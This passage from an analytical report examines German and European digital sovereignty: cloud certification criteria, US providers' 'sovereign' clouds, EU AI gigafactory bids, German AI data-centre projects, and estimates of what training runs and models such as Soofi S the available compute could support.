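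C3A is not binding, and customers choose the criteria that suit their needs. A hospital could demand that a service keep working after a break with its US supplier, while a museum might care only about where its data is stored. This flexibility is reasonable, but it weakens C3A as a label, because a provider that has passed an audit against only the easier criteria could advertise that result to customers who need the harder ones.

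The European cloud association CISPE goes further, saying that C3A offers no protection against US law and cements dependence on the big US companies, according to heise online's *Criticism of BSI framework*. The first claim is true of any catalogue, since a German authority can't change US law by publishing criteria. But a customer can still use the criteria on jurisdiction and control to rule out a provider with a US owner. Whether C3A cements dependence depends on which criteria buyers choose. If they mostly choose ones that the hyperscalers can meet, C3A will make it easier to justify buying from those companies.

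Critics also object to the BSI's closeness to the companies. The BSI signed a cooperation agreement with AWS that includes work on technical standards for separating operations, according to Amazon's *AWS and BSI sign cooperation agreement to advance cybersecurity and digital sovereignty*. FIfF (2026), an association of computer professionals, published criticism of such cooperation in its journal, alongside an article by Plattner on the BSI's dual strategy of promoting digital innovation while strengthening sovereignty. The journal uses the term "cyber dominance" for manufacturers' ability to access their customers' systems and data permanently.

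The BSI probably needs the maker's help to examine a cloud properly. But it is also helping to develop the standards for separation, and its president has publicly praised the product. It would therefore be good if the BSI published the results of a long disconnection test, including anything that failed. The BSI has acknowledged the problem in a joint statement with its French counterpart, ANSSI (2025), which warned that growing reliance on non-European technology creates significant liabilities for security, resilience and sovereignty.

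### The charge of sovereignty washing

Wildberger appeared on *Bericht aus Berlin*, a political programme of the public broadcaster ARD, on 1 November 2026, the evening before the government's annual digital summit. Beckedahl reported the next day that Wildberger had said that some US providers were now building sovereign solutions, that no data would flow out and that the parent company had no access to it. Beckedahl paraphrases the minister and strongly disagrees with him, so the exact wording and any qualifications are uncertain.

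Beckedahl calls the offers "Souveränitätswashing" (sovereignty washing), by analogy with greenwashing. He compares them to cigarettes sold as "light", a label the EU banned as misleading in 2003. In his view, a German GmbH with German staff and a data centre in Germany is only a new label if the same corporation is behind it. A supplier of updates and licences can still cut customers off, he adds. He also warns that Europe may enforce its competition rules for large platforms less firmly against Amazon and Microsoft if its own authorities and security agencies depend on them, and that money spent on US sovereign clouds doesn't go to building an alternative.

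The charge has some support as a description of the market. Knebel (2026), a consultant on digital government, writes in *Souverän ist, wer es draufdruckt* (roughly, "Whoever prints it on the box is sovereign") that the word "souverän" appeared on almost every stand at the Smart Country Convention, a trade fair for public-sector IT in October 2026, and that nearly every seller meant something different by it. Knebel wants an official seal like the Blue Angel, Germany's environmental label. Anthony (2026) reports in *Scientific simulation meets AI sovereignty and the CLOUD Act* that analysts at theCUBE Research, a US firm, graded seven hyperscalers (they use the word more broadly) in November on how much control customers get, and that none had an answer to the CLOUD Act.

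But Beckedahl treats Amazon's and Microsoft's offers as if they were the same. His description fits the Brandenburg cloud fairly well but not Delos, because SAP owns the operator and Microsoft has no login. His claim that the dependence stays the same is also too strong. An official whose mailbox is at Delos still depends on Microsoft for software, but Microsoft can no longer close the mailbox from abroad, which is what people feared after the International Criminal Court case.

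Wildberger's reported statement is also too strong. Customer data may well stay in the EU in ordinary operation. AWS promises this, and its separate accounts and EU-based staff make the promise plausible. But as a guarantee against US authorities, the statement goes further than the companies do. AWS says only that it can't hand over data it has no technical ability to read, and Microsoft's French legal director, speaking under oath, refused to give such a guarantee. The statement also covers only data, and not the risk that customers lose access to a service because it stops working.

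The minister seems concerned about dependence. In a September interview, he said he was shocked that Germany was only now waking up to the dominance of US technology companies (Peters, *Ich halte Peter Thiels Ideen für extrem abwegig*, 2026). His ministry also agreed a definition of digital sovereignty with France to reduce dependencies and support sovereign solutions from Europe (BMDS, *Deutschland und Frankreich präsentieren gemeinsame Definition von digitaler Souveränität*, 2026). But at the start of November he warned against sealing Europe off from international partners (*Wildberger*, 2026). US sovereign clouds suit this position because they promise more control without a break with the United States.

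Beckedahl proposes that the state give every transitional solution an exit date, which would make the disagreement easier to settle. If the government sees Delos as a bridge to European software, it could fund the replacement now and say when authorities should leave Delos. So far, according to the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, the federal government pays Microsoft almost half a billion euros a year for licences but invests a low tens of millions in alternatives.

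### Which risks fall and which remain

The designs reduce the risk of foreign access to data to very different degrees. Amazon's separate staff and accounts make it harder for Amazon to get at customers' files, but it still owns the German companies, so a US court could order it to instruct them to hand over data. Microsoft probably has neither the legal right nor the practical ability to obtain a ministry's files from Delos. With its air-gapped software, Google never receives the data. In each case the supplier could still try to get at the data through a manipulated update, but this would be far riskier than copying files from its own servers, and an air gap would make it harder still.

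The risk of a sudden shutdown falls too. If the tests confirm what AWS promises, a broken cable or a closed control plane in the United States should no longer stop the Brandenburg cloud within minutes. The companies in Brandenburg could also technically keep serving someone on the US sanctions list without their parent's systems. However, the parent could not approve this, and it would probably rather lose one customer than test how the US Treasury reacts. For a judge or activist on the list, the Brandenburg cloud is therefore probably not much safer than the ordinary one. Delos offers better protection, but only to public authorities, and SAP would have to weigh its own US business.

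All of these services still depend on updates, and only a long disconnection test would show how well each could run without them. *Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) explains that the EU's proposed CADA would exclude non-European providers from its highest level because of this sort of dependence.

These designs protect customers least against the risk of high prices, and may increase it. The Brandenburg cloud lets customers keep their AWS skills and much of their AWS-specific software, so moving there is easier than moving to a European provider. This is convenient for a bank that would have stayed with Amazon anyway, but it gives a bank that was about to leave a reason to stay, and a few years later that bank will have even more systems that only run on AWS. A ministry using Delos would be in a similar position when its licences came up for renewal, because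 it would have to pay what Microsoft asked or retrain its staff and convert its documents and software.

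## German and European projects and the cooperation behind them

A European operator would remove some of the dependence that customers still have when they use US companies' sovereign clouds. The German government hopes companies will cooperate to build European alternatives, but so far the largest European-run projects in Germany each belong to a single company.

### What the plan promises

The gigafactory is the most concrete measure. The German government wants a public-private partnership between a consortium led by a German private operator, the European Commission and the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, the EU body that buys and runs Europe's shared supercomputers. The government calls the gigafactory a primarily commercial project that has to pay for itself, but also wants it to serve researchers, public authorities and the federal security agencies. It will also push for European technology,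 for example by asking that a European company design at least some of the chips.

The plan also relies on "important projects of common European interest", or IPCEIs, in which several EU countries subsidise linked research and industrial projects. The government wants to continue the existing cloud IPCEI, advance two more, one on AI and one on edge computing, and connect all three. The AI IPCEI would fund a large shared model, basic training technology, open standards and first industrial applications. A fourth, on semiconductors, should develop European AI chips.

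The planned "Digital Sovereignty" platform is the vaguest of these measures. It is a forum for start-ups, industrial users, telecoms companies, data centre operators and researchers. The government also wants to use it to make the state an anchor customer, meaning a large early buyer whose orders make an investment safer.

The plan gives no sum for any of these measures.

### How an IPCEI works

EU law normally forbids governments from giving companies subsidies that distort competition. The EU treaty makes an exception for important projects of common European interest, which can receive much larger subsidies than usual if the European Commission approves.

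The process begins when several governments, normally at least four, agree on a theme and ask companies for proposals. The companies link their projects across borders, and the governments submit the whole package to the Commission. Each government then pays the companies in its own country. The companies must contribute their own money and share results outside the project.

The subsidy can't be larger than the funding gap, which is the difference between what a project costs and what it will probably earn, both in today's money. If a new cloud program costs 100 million euros to develop and should earn 70 million, the government can pay at most 30 million. If the program later earns much more than expected, the company may have to pay some of the subsidy back.

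In December 2023 the Commission approved the cloud IPCEI, under which seven countries, including Germany, can provide up to 1.2 billion euros. It expected the participating companies to add 1.4 billion. Nineteen companies take part directly, including SAP, Deutsche Telekom and Siemens. They are developing software, much of it open-source, that should let a customer spread its work over data centres belonging to different providers.

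The cloud IPCEI's total of 2.6 billion euros covers several years and seven countries. By Synergy's estimate, US cloud providers invest the same amount in Europe in about three and a half weeks. The comparison is a little unfair, because the US providers spend largely on buildings and servers, while the cloud IPCEI pays for research, development and first industrial use. For the same reason, the cloud IPCEI will add few megawatts of data centre capacity even if it succeeds. It would mainly make switching providers easier, which would help only if there were enough European capacity to switch to.

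### What became of Gaia-X

The government lists Gaia-X among Germany's strengths, as one of the European programmes that Germany helps to shape. Peter Altmaier, then the economics minister, presented the idea in 2019, and Germany and France launched it in 2020 with eleven founding members from each country. Many people expected it to become a European rival to Amazon's cloud.

Gaia-X's founders planned to connect existing providers through common rules, not to build a large new data centre. Each provider would describe its services in the same machine-readable format, with evidence about matters such as where it stores data. Customers could then compare services, combine them and move between them.

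Gaia-X also admitted Amazon, Microsoft and Google, along with the Chinese companies Alibaba and Huawei. There was a good argument for this, since a standard for switching providers is of little use if the providers with most of the customers ignore it. But it gave the hyperscalers a say in a project that many members had joined to become less dependent on them. The French cloud company Scaleway, a founding member, left in 2021 over their influence. Gaia-X does reserve its board seats for European companies, and only providers with European headquarters can get its highest label.

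Today Gaia-X is mostly an association that writes rules, issues labels and supports "data spaces", in which companies exchange data under agreed conditions. The best known is Catena-X, which car makers and their suppliers use to share information about parts and supply chains. This work is useful, but Gaia-X has added practically no computing capacity. It is fairer to judge it as a standards body, though European cloud providers' market share hasn't risen since Gaia-X began.

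### From a joint German bid to rival bids

The gigafactories were supposed to provide actual computing capacity. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a 20 billion euro fund for five of them, each with about 100,000 of the newest AI chips. That June, SAP, Deutsche Telekom, Ionos, the Schwarz Group and Siemens were negotiating a joint application, according to Knobloch's heise online article *Media report*. Ionos is a German web hosting and cloud company, and the Schwarz Group owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland.

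The companies had good reasons to talk to each other. Thomas Saueressig, a member of SAP's executive board, said such a project was "only possible in partnership". Telekom's subsidiary T-Systems wanted a leading role in building independent infrastructure, and Ionos called the EU initiative an important step towards digital sovereignty. The public sector was also offering to pay up to 35% of the investment.

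The federal government was not well prepared at this point. In *Hurdles for the AI Gigafactory* (2025), the German internet industry association eco complained that it was not even clear which ministry was responsible for AI and data centres. It also warned about grid capacity and a shortage of skilled workers.

The EU's first, non-binding round for AI gigafactories drew 76 proposals from 16 countries, according to Digital Watch's *Europe prepares formal call for AI Gigafactory projects*. Most of them would have to merge or drop out. The idea of a single German bid failed, partly because SAP and Siemens had been very reserved in expressing interest, according to *Digitale Souveränität*, a dpa story in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung.

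By the end of July 2026, Telekom, Schwarz and Ionos were preparing separate bids, with Ionos working alongside the construction group Hochtief. Impossible Cloud from Hamburg and Blue Swan from Bavaria were also interested. A week later, Polarise (2026) announced that it intended to bid as part of a consortium.

The companies' interests probably contributed to the split. SAP and Siemens mainly sell software and industrial products, so they can rent computing capacity without owning a share of an expensive data centre. Telekom, Schwarz and Ionos all sell cloud services and compete for the same customers. In a joint data centre, they would have had to agree on who signs the contracts, whose control plane runs the machines and who pays for chips that nobody rents.

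Cooperation has gone further in northern Europe. In November 2026 Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton announced a joint bid for an AI gigafactory spread over Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, according to *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026). Nokia would supply the network between the sites, while Nscale and Verda would provide the platforms for training and running models. The consortium has divided the work more clearly than the German companies did, but it hasn't won the bid yet, and the Swedish site still has no location.

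### The terms of the EU call

The formal call for up to seven gigafactories, instead of five, opened on 30 July 2026. It has two lots, or classes of project, and EuroHPC pays for each project in two phases. According to Agence Europe, Germany is one of five countries taking part in the second lot, which is for the larger sites.

| | Lot 1 | Lot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
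| EU money per project, phase 1 | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| EU money per project, phase 2 | Up to €400 million more | Up to €800 million more |
| AI chips after phase 2 | At least 3 times as many as Europe's largest AI factory | At least 4 times as many, and at least 100,000 |
| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

"AI factories" are the EU's existing, smaller AI centres, which it has attached to public supercomputers. Two of them are in Germany.

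The public share of the programme is up to 10 billion euros. If all seven projects received the maximum, the EU would pay:

4 × €0.5 billion + 3 × €1 billion = €5 billion

The participating countries would add the rest from their own budgets. However, only about 1 billion euros was committed when the call opened, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026). The EU would pay the same amount for the first phase of all seven projects (4 × €100 million + 3 × €200 million), so the committed money is probably for that phase alone. The other 20 billion euros should come from private investors.

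The EU and the member states buy computing time as an anchor customer, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches AI Gigafactories call* (2026). The public money therefore gives the operator some guaranteed income rather than a simple building grant, but the operator has to find other customers for the remaining capacity.

Telekom's chief executive, Tim Höttges, objected to these terms at a press conference in November. According to Bernhard, in *Ausverkauft*, he said that the EU had originally intended to guarantee 30 to 35% utilisation. Because the guarantee covers only the computing part of the project, he expects it to amount to 10 to 15% at most. Operators would also have to hold 60% of their capacity for the public sector. If the public sector bought only 15% of a site's capacity, a further 45% would stand reserved but unpaid:

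60% − 15% = 45%

On a site with 100,000 chips, that would be 45,000 chips. Höttges said his investors could not finance this at the moment.

He is a possible bidder who wants better terms, so he has a reason to describe the present ones as badly as he can. The loss would also be smaller if operators could rent out reserved chips that the public sector didn't need. But a rough check supports his general point. Schwarz has announced a site in Lübbenau with room for the same number of chips at a cost of 11 billion euros. The maximum EU contribution in lot 2 is 1 billion, and if Germany matched it, the public share would be:

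2 ÷ 11 ≈ 18%

That is about half the 35% that the EU offered in 2025, and close to the range Höttges gave.

### The state of the call in December 2026

The original deadline for both lots was 12 November. EuroHPC moved the second lot's deadline to 3 December, and on 5 November it moved the first lot's to February to give member states more time to commit money.

On 4 December, the day after bidding closed for the larger sites, Seyfferth (2026) reported in *Vodafone und Ionos verlassen Hochtiefs KI-Konsortium* that Ionos and the telecoms company Vodafone were leaving Hochtief's consortium. He cited the business newspaper *Handelsblatt*. The terms that worry Höttges may also have put them off, but that is a guess. Their departure is a particular problem for Hochtief because the German government wants a German data centre operator to lead the consortium. Hochtief is mainly a construction company,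 and Ionos was the obvious candidate for that role.

Telekom had also not yet decided in November whether to invest, although Höttges said that if it built a gigafactory, it would prefer Bavaria. In his view, Germany urgently needs at least one but Telekom does not, and the company would build one only if it could earn money from it.

The German government has less influence over which AI gigafactory bids win than its plan may suggest. In July, it insisted on an award for Germany, according to the headline of *Bundesregierung pocht auf Zuschlag für KI-Superrechenzentren* (2026). But member states have no role in evaluating bids or choosing the winners, according to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories*. EuroHPC's governing board decides with help from independent experts. The government can mainly help by offering money and making it easier to get land, permits and a grid connection.

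In March the government still expected EuroHPC to choose the winners that summer, but EuroHPC now plans to choose them in early 2027. The winners should start operating within 18 months, so a German gigafactory is unlikely to run before the second half of 2028. It would reach its full size only in the second phase.

### Telekom's AI cloud in Munich

Deutsche Telekom built a smaller AI data centre in Munich without waiting for the EU. The company's *AI Sovereignty for Germany and Europe* describes it as a "speedboat" independent of the gigafactory programme. The service, called the Industrial AI Cloud, opened in February 2026.

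Polarise is responsible for the specialised building infrastructure of Deutsche Telekom's AI factory in Munich, from the power supply to the racks, according to Polarise (2025). The factory is the 12 MW plant that Reuters described as Polarise's, so listing a Polarise plant and a Telekom plant in Munich separately would count the same capacity twice. T-Systems runs the infrastructure and the platform, SAP supplies business applications and AI software, and Siemens contributes simulation programs, according to RCR Wireless' *Deutsche Telekom launches industrial AI factory in Munich*. Nvidia supplies the chips, nearly 10,000 in the first stage.

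In the company statement *For a sovereign Germany*, Schindera says Telekom took six months to go from idea to launch. The project used a site already under construction, which probably explains much of the speed.

When the data centre opened, customers had rented the first servers, but the four computer rooms were far from complete, according to heise online's *Telekom data center to boost German AI performance by half*. The increase of half in the headline must be measured against a much smaller baseline than Bitkom's 530 MW, since 12 MW is only about 2% of that. Newer chips do more computing per megawatt, but hardly enough to explain the difference.

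By November the site was sold out, according to Ferri Abolhassan, the head of T-Systems. Telekom is now doubling the number of chips and raising the site's power to 20 MW. Customers include Siemens, Daimler Truck, the robotics companies Agile Robots and Wandelbots, and the legal AI company Noxtua. A research project is also using the site to train Soofi, an open-source European language model with around 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model).

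"Sold out" is Telekom's own description, and the company has not said what it charges to rent the chips. Some early customers are also partners in the project. Siemens supplies software for the cloud, and robots from Agile Robots worked on the site's cabling. Their demand is still real, and it suggests that partners can help a new data centre by renting some of its chips, which reduces the risk that it stands empty.

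The expansion costs just under 250 million euros, compared with about a billion for the first stage. If the stated figures of 12 MW for the first stage and 20 MW after the expansion measure the same thing, the expansion costs about 31 million euros per added megawatt, compared with 83 million per megawatt for the first stage. The billion probably includes the building's power and cooling, which both stages share, and perhaps software and other contributions by the partners.

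Abolhassan said that money, land and even electricity are available, but that everyone who offers them asks whether Telekom can find enough customers. Höttges likewise said that neither the location nor the power supply limited a gigafactory. In Bitkom's survey, by contrast, most of the industry named the grid as the biggest challenge. Telekom may simply have good sites. But if other European operators have the same experience, reliable customers would help them more than the plan's measures on electricity and land would.

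### Schwarz's data centres and STACKIT

The Schwarz Group has the largest German project. It is investing 11 billion euros in a data centre in Lübbenau, south-east of Berlin, according to Industriemagazin's *Lidl gegen die Tech-Giganten*. When the company announced the project in November 2025, it planned an initial capacity of about 200 MW and expected to finish the first modules by the end of 2027.

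The site will have room for up to 100,000 AI chips, according to Industriemagazin's *Lidl wird Tech-Konzern*. That capacity doesn't mean Schwarz has ordered that many chips, and the company could fill part of the site with ordinary cloud servers.

Schwarz's cloud, STACKIT, already runs in other data centres. It grew out of the IT department that serves Lidl and Kaufland, and Schwarz later opened it to outside customers. Schwarz has an advantage over Telekom because thousands of its own shops need computers for tills, warehouses and orders, so it can fill some of its capacity before it wins outside customers. It is also privately owned, so it doesn't have to convince stock market investors that a data centre will soon make a profit.

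In August 2026 Schwarz announced a second large site in Dummerstorf, near Rostock. If the authorities approve it, the site would cost 5.6 billion euros and reach 240 MW by 2033, according to *Deutschland bekommt ein neues KI-Rechenzentrum für 5,6 Milliarden Euro* (Hesse, 2026). In the long run, it could grow to 1 gigawatt. The planned cost is about 23 million euros per megawatt, compared with about 55 million in Lübbenau. So Schwarz either plans fewer expensive AI chips in Dummerstorf or has not included all the computers in the price.

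### Polarise's plan for Amberg

Polarise wants to build its own 30 MW AI data centre in Amberg, in eastern Bavaria. According to Reuters, it would double the computing capacity that German companies run. In November 2026, the land purchase and planning approval were reportedly still incomplete.

At Munich's costs per megawatt, a fully equipped plant of this size would cost between 0.9 and 2.5 billion euros, which is a lot for a start-up. Lenders would probably want signed customers first, which may be one reason Polarise is also looking for partners for an EU bid. Its work in Munich shows that it can build such a plant, but Telekom found the customers there.

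| Site | Operator | Planned size | Announced cost | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich | Deutsche Telekom, with Polarise's infrastructure | 20 MW | About €1.25 billion in two stages | First stage running and sold out; expansion announced |
| Lübbenau | Schwarz Group | About 200 MW at first | €11 billion | Not yet open; first modules due by the end of 2027 |
| Dummerstorf | Schwarz Group | 240 MW by 2033 | €5.6 billion | Announced, subject to permits |
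| Amberg | Polarise | 30 MW | Perhaps €0.9–2.5 billion (estimate from Munich's costs) | Land purchase and planning approval incomplete |

Together the four sites would have about 490 MW, of which 12 MW is running. All four will probably depend on US chips for some years.

### Has cooperation added capacity?

Cooperation between competitors has a poor record. The joint German gigafactory bid collapsed before construction began, Gaia-X shifted to working on standards, and the cloud IPCEI mostly produces software. None of the three has added a commercial data centre in Germany that a single company would not have built alone.

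Munich is a better example, though the cooperation there is of a different kind: Telekom, Polarise, SAP and Nvidia each supply something the others need, as in an ordinary business contract. Polarise might have finished the building without Telekom but taken longer to fill it. Telekom would have had to find another site if Polarise had not been involved, and the launch would probably have been later. The partnership therefore seems to have made some capacity available sooner, but it is harder to say whether it created any that would never have existed otherwise. Nvidia, the one partner the others could not easily have replaced, is American.

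Lübbenau is evidence that a European company can build on a large scale alone. Schwarz, a German company, announced a site for 100,000 chips there before the EU had opened its call. If Schwarz won EU money for the site, some of it might pay for capacity that Schwarz was going to build anyway. The public would still get computing time in return, and perhaps a site with more AI chips and fewer ordinary servers.

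Public support could matter more for Telekom. Höttges says his investors will not finance a gigafactory on the current terms, but that Telekom wants to build one if it can make money. If the government guaranteed to buy more computing time, Telekom might therefore build a data centre that would not otherwise exist. The government could test this fairly cheaply by offering to buy the extra time only if the operator builds beyond what it has already announced.

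Cooperation between governments has already worked for research. The EU, the German government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia jointly paid for the JUPITER supercomputer, which no company would have built for scientists at its own expense. JUPITER has more than twice as many AI chips as the first stage in Munich. Its public owners did not need it to earn a profit, so it avoided the problem the gigafactories now face.

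The commercial projects will have to grow quickly to change Germany's overall position. If Munich's expansion, Lübbenau's first 200 MW and Amberg all opened by 2030, and all of it were for AI, they would add 238 MW:

238 ÷ 1,590 ≈ 15%

That is 15% of the AI capacity Germany has to add to meet its target. A gigafactory of more than 100 MW, which Höttges considers possible, could raise the share above 20%. Dummerstorf would contribute little by the plan's target date, since Schwarz does not expect to reach 240 MW there until three years later.

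## What European-run computing can train and run

The Munich site has only about 2% of Germany's AI capacity, but its chips could in principle complete a training run as large as those used for most of the AI models the US company Anthropic released in 2026. A European developer who tried this would still lack much of what Anthropic has and depend on Nvidia for the next set of chips.

### A large training run in Munich

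Engineers measure the size of a training run in operations, meaning single multiplications or additions. Nvidia's B200, the fastest chip in Munich, can do about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit number format that developers often use for training. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. With 10,000 B200s working at 40% of full speed, a run of 10^26 operations would take:

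10^26 ÷ (10,000 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 11 million seconds ≈ 129 days

This is too optimistic for Munich, because not all of its chips are B200s. heise online reports a mix of B200 systems and servers with RTX 6000 Pro chips, and Telekom has not published the split. The RTX chip does about a quarter as many operations per second as the B200 and lacks its fast direct links to other chips, so it is better suited to simulations and running models than to training them. A server with eight B200s draws up to about 14 kilowatts, so 10,000 B200s would need about 18 MW. The first stage in Munich has 12 MW, which suggests a substantial share of the chips are RTX.

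In *Germany's first AI factory for industry officially goes into operation in Munich*, Kühn gives Telekom's own figure for the site's computing power as up to 0.5 exaflops, or 5 × 10^17 operations a second. That is about a forty-fifth of what 10,000 B200s could do at full speed. The figure probably refers to the more exact arithmetic that engineers need for simulations, so it is a poor guide to AI training.

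The 40% is also an assumption, and a real training run in Munich allows a check. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, describe how a German consortium trained the language model Soofi S there between 24 March and 13 May 2026. The run took about 253,000 chip-hours on up to 512 B200s. The model processed 26.7 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and used 3.2 billion of its 31.6 billion parameters for each one. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per token for each parameter in use, two to compute the output and four to work out the corrections:

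6 × (3.2 × 10^9) × (26.7 × 10^12) ≈ 5 × 10^23

At full speed, the chips could have done about 2 × 10^24 operations in the same time, so the team achieved roughly 25% of that. The true figure may be slightly higher because the rule leaves out some of the work.

| Machine | Days for 10^26 operations at 40% | At 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Munich, if all 10,000 chips were B200s | 129 | 206 |
| Munich, using 5,000 B200s | 257 | 412 |
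| JUPITER, 24,000 older Nvidia chips at about 10^15 operations a second | 121 | 193 |
| A gigafactory with 100,000 B200s | 13 | 21 |

The last row is probably too optimistic, since very large clusters lose more time to broken chips and slow connections. A gigafactory would probably also have newer chips than the B200.

### The comparison with Claude

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10^26 operations to train. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) adds that this figure includes post-training, the later stage that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant.

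Munich could therefore do the computation for such a model in four months to a little over a year. The most powerful models may need more. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the same post, points out that "most" does not rule out that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models used more than 10^26 operations, and he considers 3 × 10^26 for Fable. If this outsider's guess is right, a similar run would take over a year in Munich even with 10,000 B200s at 40% utilisation, but about 39 days in a gigafactory.

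But the same number of operations can produce very different models. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, and leading companies keep many of these to themselves. A German team could train a model in Munich with 10^26 operations and still end up with one much weaker than Claude. Once a method becomes public, though, developers who are behind can use it to train a better model on the same chips, without more power.

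The Munich site was also sold out by November, so a developer who wanted all its chips for four months would have to displace everyone who rents there.

### Why the largest sites are so much bigger

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a list by a US research group, estimates the power available to the computers at the biggest AI sites. In September, Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, was the largest in operation, with about 946 MW. By November it was second to the site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, which has about 1,037 MW. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

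Colossus 2 has nearly 50 times the power that Munich will have after its expansion. New Carlisle has about one and a half times the 670 MW that Bitkom counts for AI and high-performance computing in all of Germany. A Microsoft site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 MW in 2028, slightly more than Germany's target for all its AI capacity in 2030.

The planned gigafactories look more competitive in size, but they are coming late. Knobloch reported that when the EU announced them in 2025, it wanted each to have about four times as many chips as its existing AI factories and planned to specialise them in training particularly complex models. In computing power, 100,000 B200s equal roughly 225,000 of Nvidia's older H100s. By Epoch AI's count, the world's largest AI site passed that size in the first half of 2025, and the record has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. A German gigafactory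 is unlikely to open before the second half of 2028.

Even if most Claude models needed less than 10^26 operations, a gigawatt site is useful because it lets a company try many versions of a model, discard most of them and serve millions of users at the same time. If Colossus 2 consisted entirely of B200 servers, it would hold about 530,000 chips and could in theory complete 10^26 operations in two and a half days, which is faster than any developer needs for one run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's research, training and running of models together used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025.

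### What a final training run leaves out

The Soofi team avoided much of the usual development work because Nvidia had already done it. It used the design of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano model without changes, so it did not have to test dozens of alternatives. About half of the material in the first and longest training phase came from Nemotron-CC, web text that Nvidia had already sorted by quality and partly rewritten. Droste and colleagues still ran their own tests of data and design, and they discarded a final training stage of 300 billion tokens because it brought no clear improvement.

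A leading AI company has nobody to copy, so it has to run the failed experiments itself. It also has to collect or buy data and write the many practice tasks used to train a model to program or do research.

The final training run can be one of the cheaper parts of developing a model. In Munich, a run of 10^26 operations at 40% utilization would take about 31 million chip-hours. Telekom has not published its prices, but at a hypothetical 3 euros per chip-hour, the bill would be about 93 million euros, less than a tenth of what the site cost. A German company or ministry could afford that. Finding a few hundred people who can use the chips well would be harder, because US companies are competing for them.

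Researchers also need computing to run existing AI models, which increasingly do part of the research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* states that AI systems have begun to automate more of their own development. A European developer without access to the strongest models would therefore have weaker research tools as well as fewer chips.

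### Models trained on German machines

Soofi S is the best evidence so far of what German-run computing can produce. The economics ministry paid for it through the cloud IPCEI, so European cooperation has at least produced a working model, though no data centre. The model is small by current standards. A training run of 10^26 operations would use about 200 times as much computing as Soofi S did.

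The model does well for its size. Droste and colleagues compared it with 15 other models whose weights are public. It had the best overall scores in English and German among the models whose developers also publish their data and training code. It scored 1.5 points higher than the American Olmo 3 32B in English and 5.9 points higher than the Swiss Apertus 70B in German. It also matched or beat every European model in the comparison on every German test. Those European models included Teuken 7B, which an earlier German project had trained on JUWELS, an older public supercomputer at Jülich.

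Soofi S does less well against the best open-weight models from elsewhere. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reports that it scored 56 points on German competition mathematics, while Alibaba's Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, a model of similar size and design, scored 76.5. Soofi S is also weak at recalling facts. When asked to find the most frequent words in a text of more than about 32,000 tokens, it got around 3% right, while Nvidia's version of the same design got 60 to 64%.

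The consortium tests its own model, which is usually a reason for caution, but it also publishes the training data, so outsiders can find mistakes that would be hard to find if the data were secret. After the release, outsiders found that the data contained rephrased questions from GPQA, a science test the team had used in its comparison. The team dropped GPQA from the comparison and recalculated all the results, and the ranking stayed the same.

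The comparison leaves out Claude, GPT and Gemini, so it does not measure the gap with the best closed models, which is probably large. The project is aiming for about 100 billion parameters, and a bigger version, Soofi L, was already in training in July.

JUPITER could support larger projects. At the same level of efficiency, its 24,000 older chips could do slightly more operations than 10,000 B200s. But JUPITER is a shared research machine, and a four-month run on all of it would keep climate researchers and physicists from using it during that time.

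### How many people Munich could serve

Kühn writes that the computing power in Munich would allow all 450 million EU citizens to use an AI assistant at the same time. The Soofi figures make it possible to test this. In the consortium's measurements, Soofi S generated about 4,800 tokens per second on each chip while working on 32 long texts in parallel. If all 10,000 chips in Munich managed the same, each EU citizen would get:

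(10,000 × 4,800) ÷ 450 million ≈ 0.11 tokens per second

That is about one token every nine seconds, far too slow for a conversation. Over a whole day, it adds up to about 9,200 tokens per person, or several pages of text. The Munich site might therefore just be able to give everyone in the EU a few short answers a day from a small model, if requests were spread evenly across day and night.

Larger models produce fewer tokens per chip. Professional users also need more tokens, because an AI agent that writes software can use millions on one task. The Munich data centre could probably supply tens or hundreds of thousands of people doing professional work, depending on the model and the task. That is enough for a large ministry or several big companies, but not for the German economy.

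### Open-weight models as a fallback

If a German hospital downloads an open-weight model and runs it on German-operated chips, the developer can't switch the model off, change it or raise its price, and the patients' data stays with the operator. The hospital can also train the model further on its own documents.

Running a model takes few chips. Soofi S takes up about 63 gigabytes and fits on a single RTX chip in Munich. According to Fraunhofer IIS's *Soofi*, the model can run in places including a customer's own building and a private cloud. A model with 700 billion parameters takes up about 700 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, which is about half the memory of one server with eight B200s. The capacity Germany would need in an emergency depends on the number of users rather than the size of the model.

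The best open-weight models are Chinese. In October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai led the open-weight models on a measure of cyber capabilities in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. It matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The gap may differ for other kinds of work. A lag of half a year matters little to an office that summarises applications, but it could matter a lot to a hospital that wants to find security flaws in its software before attackers do.

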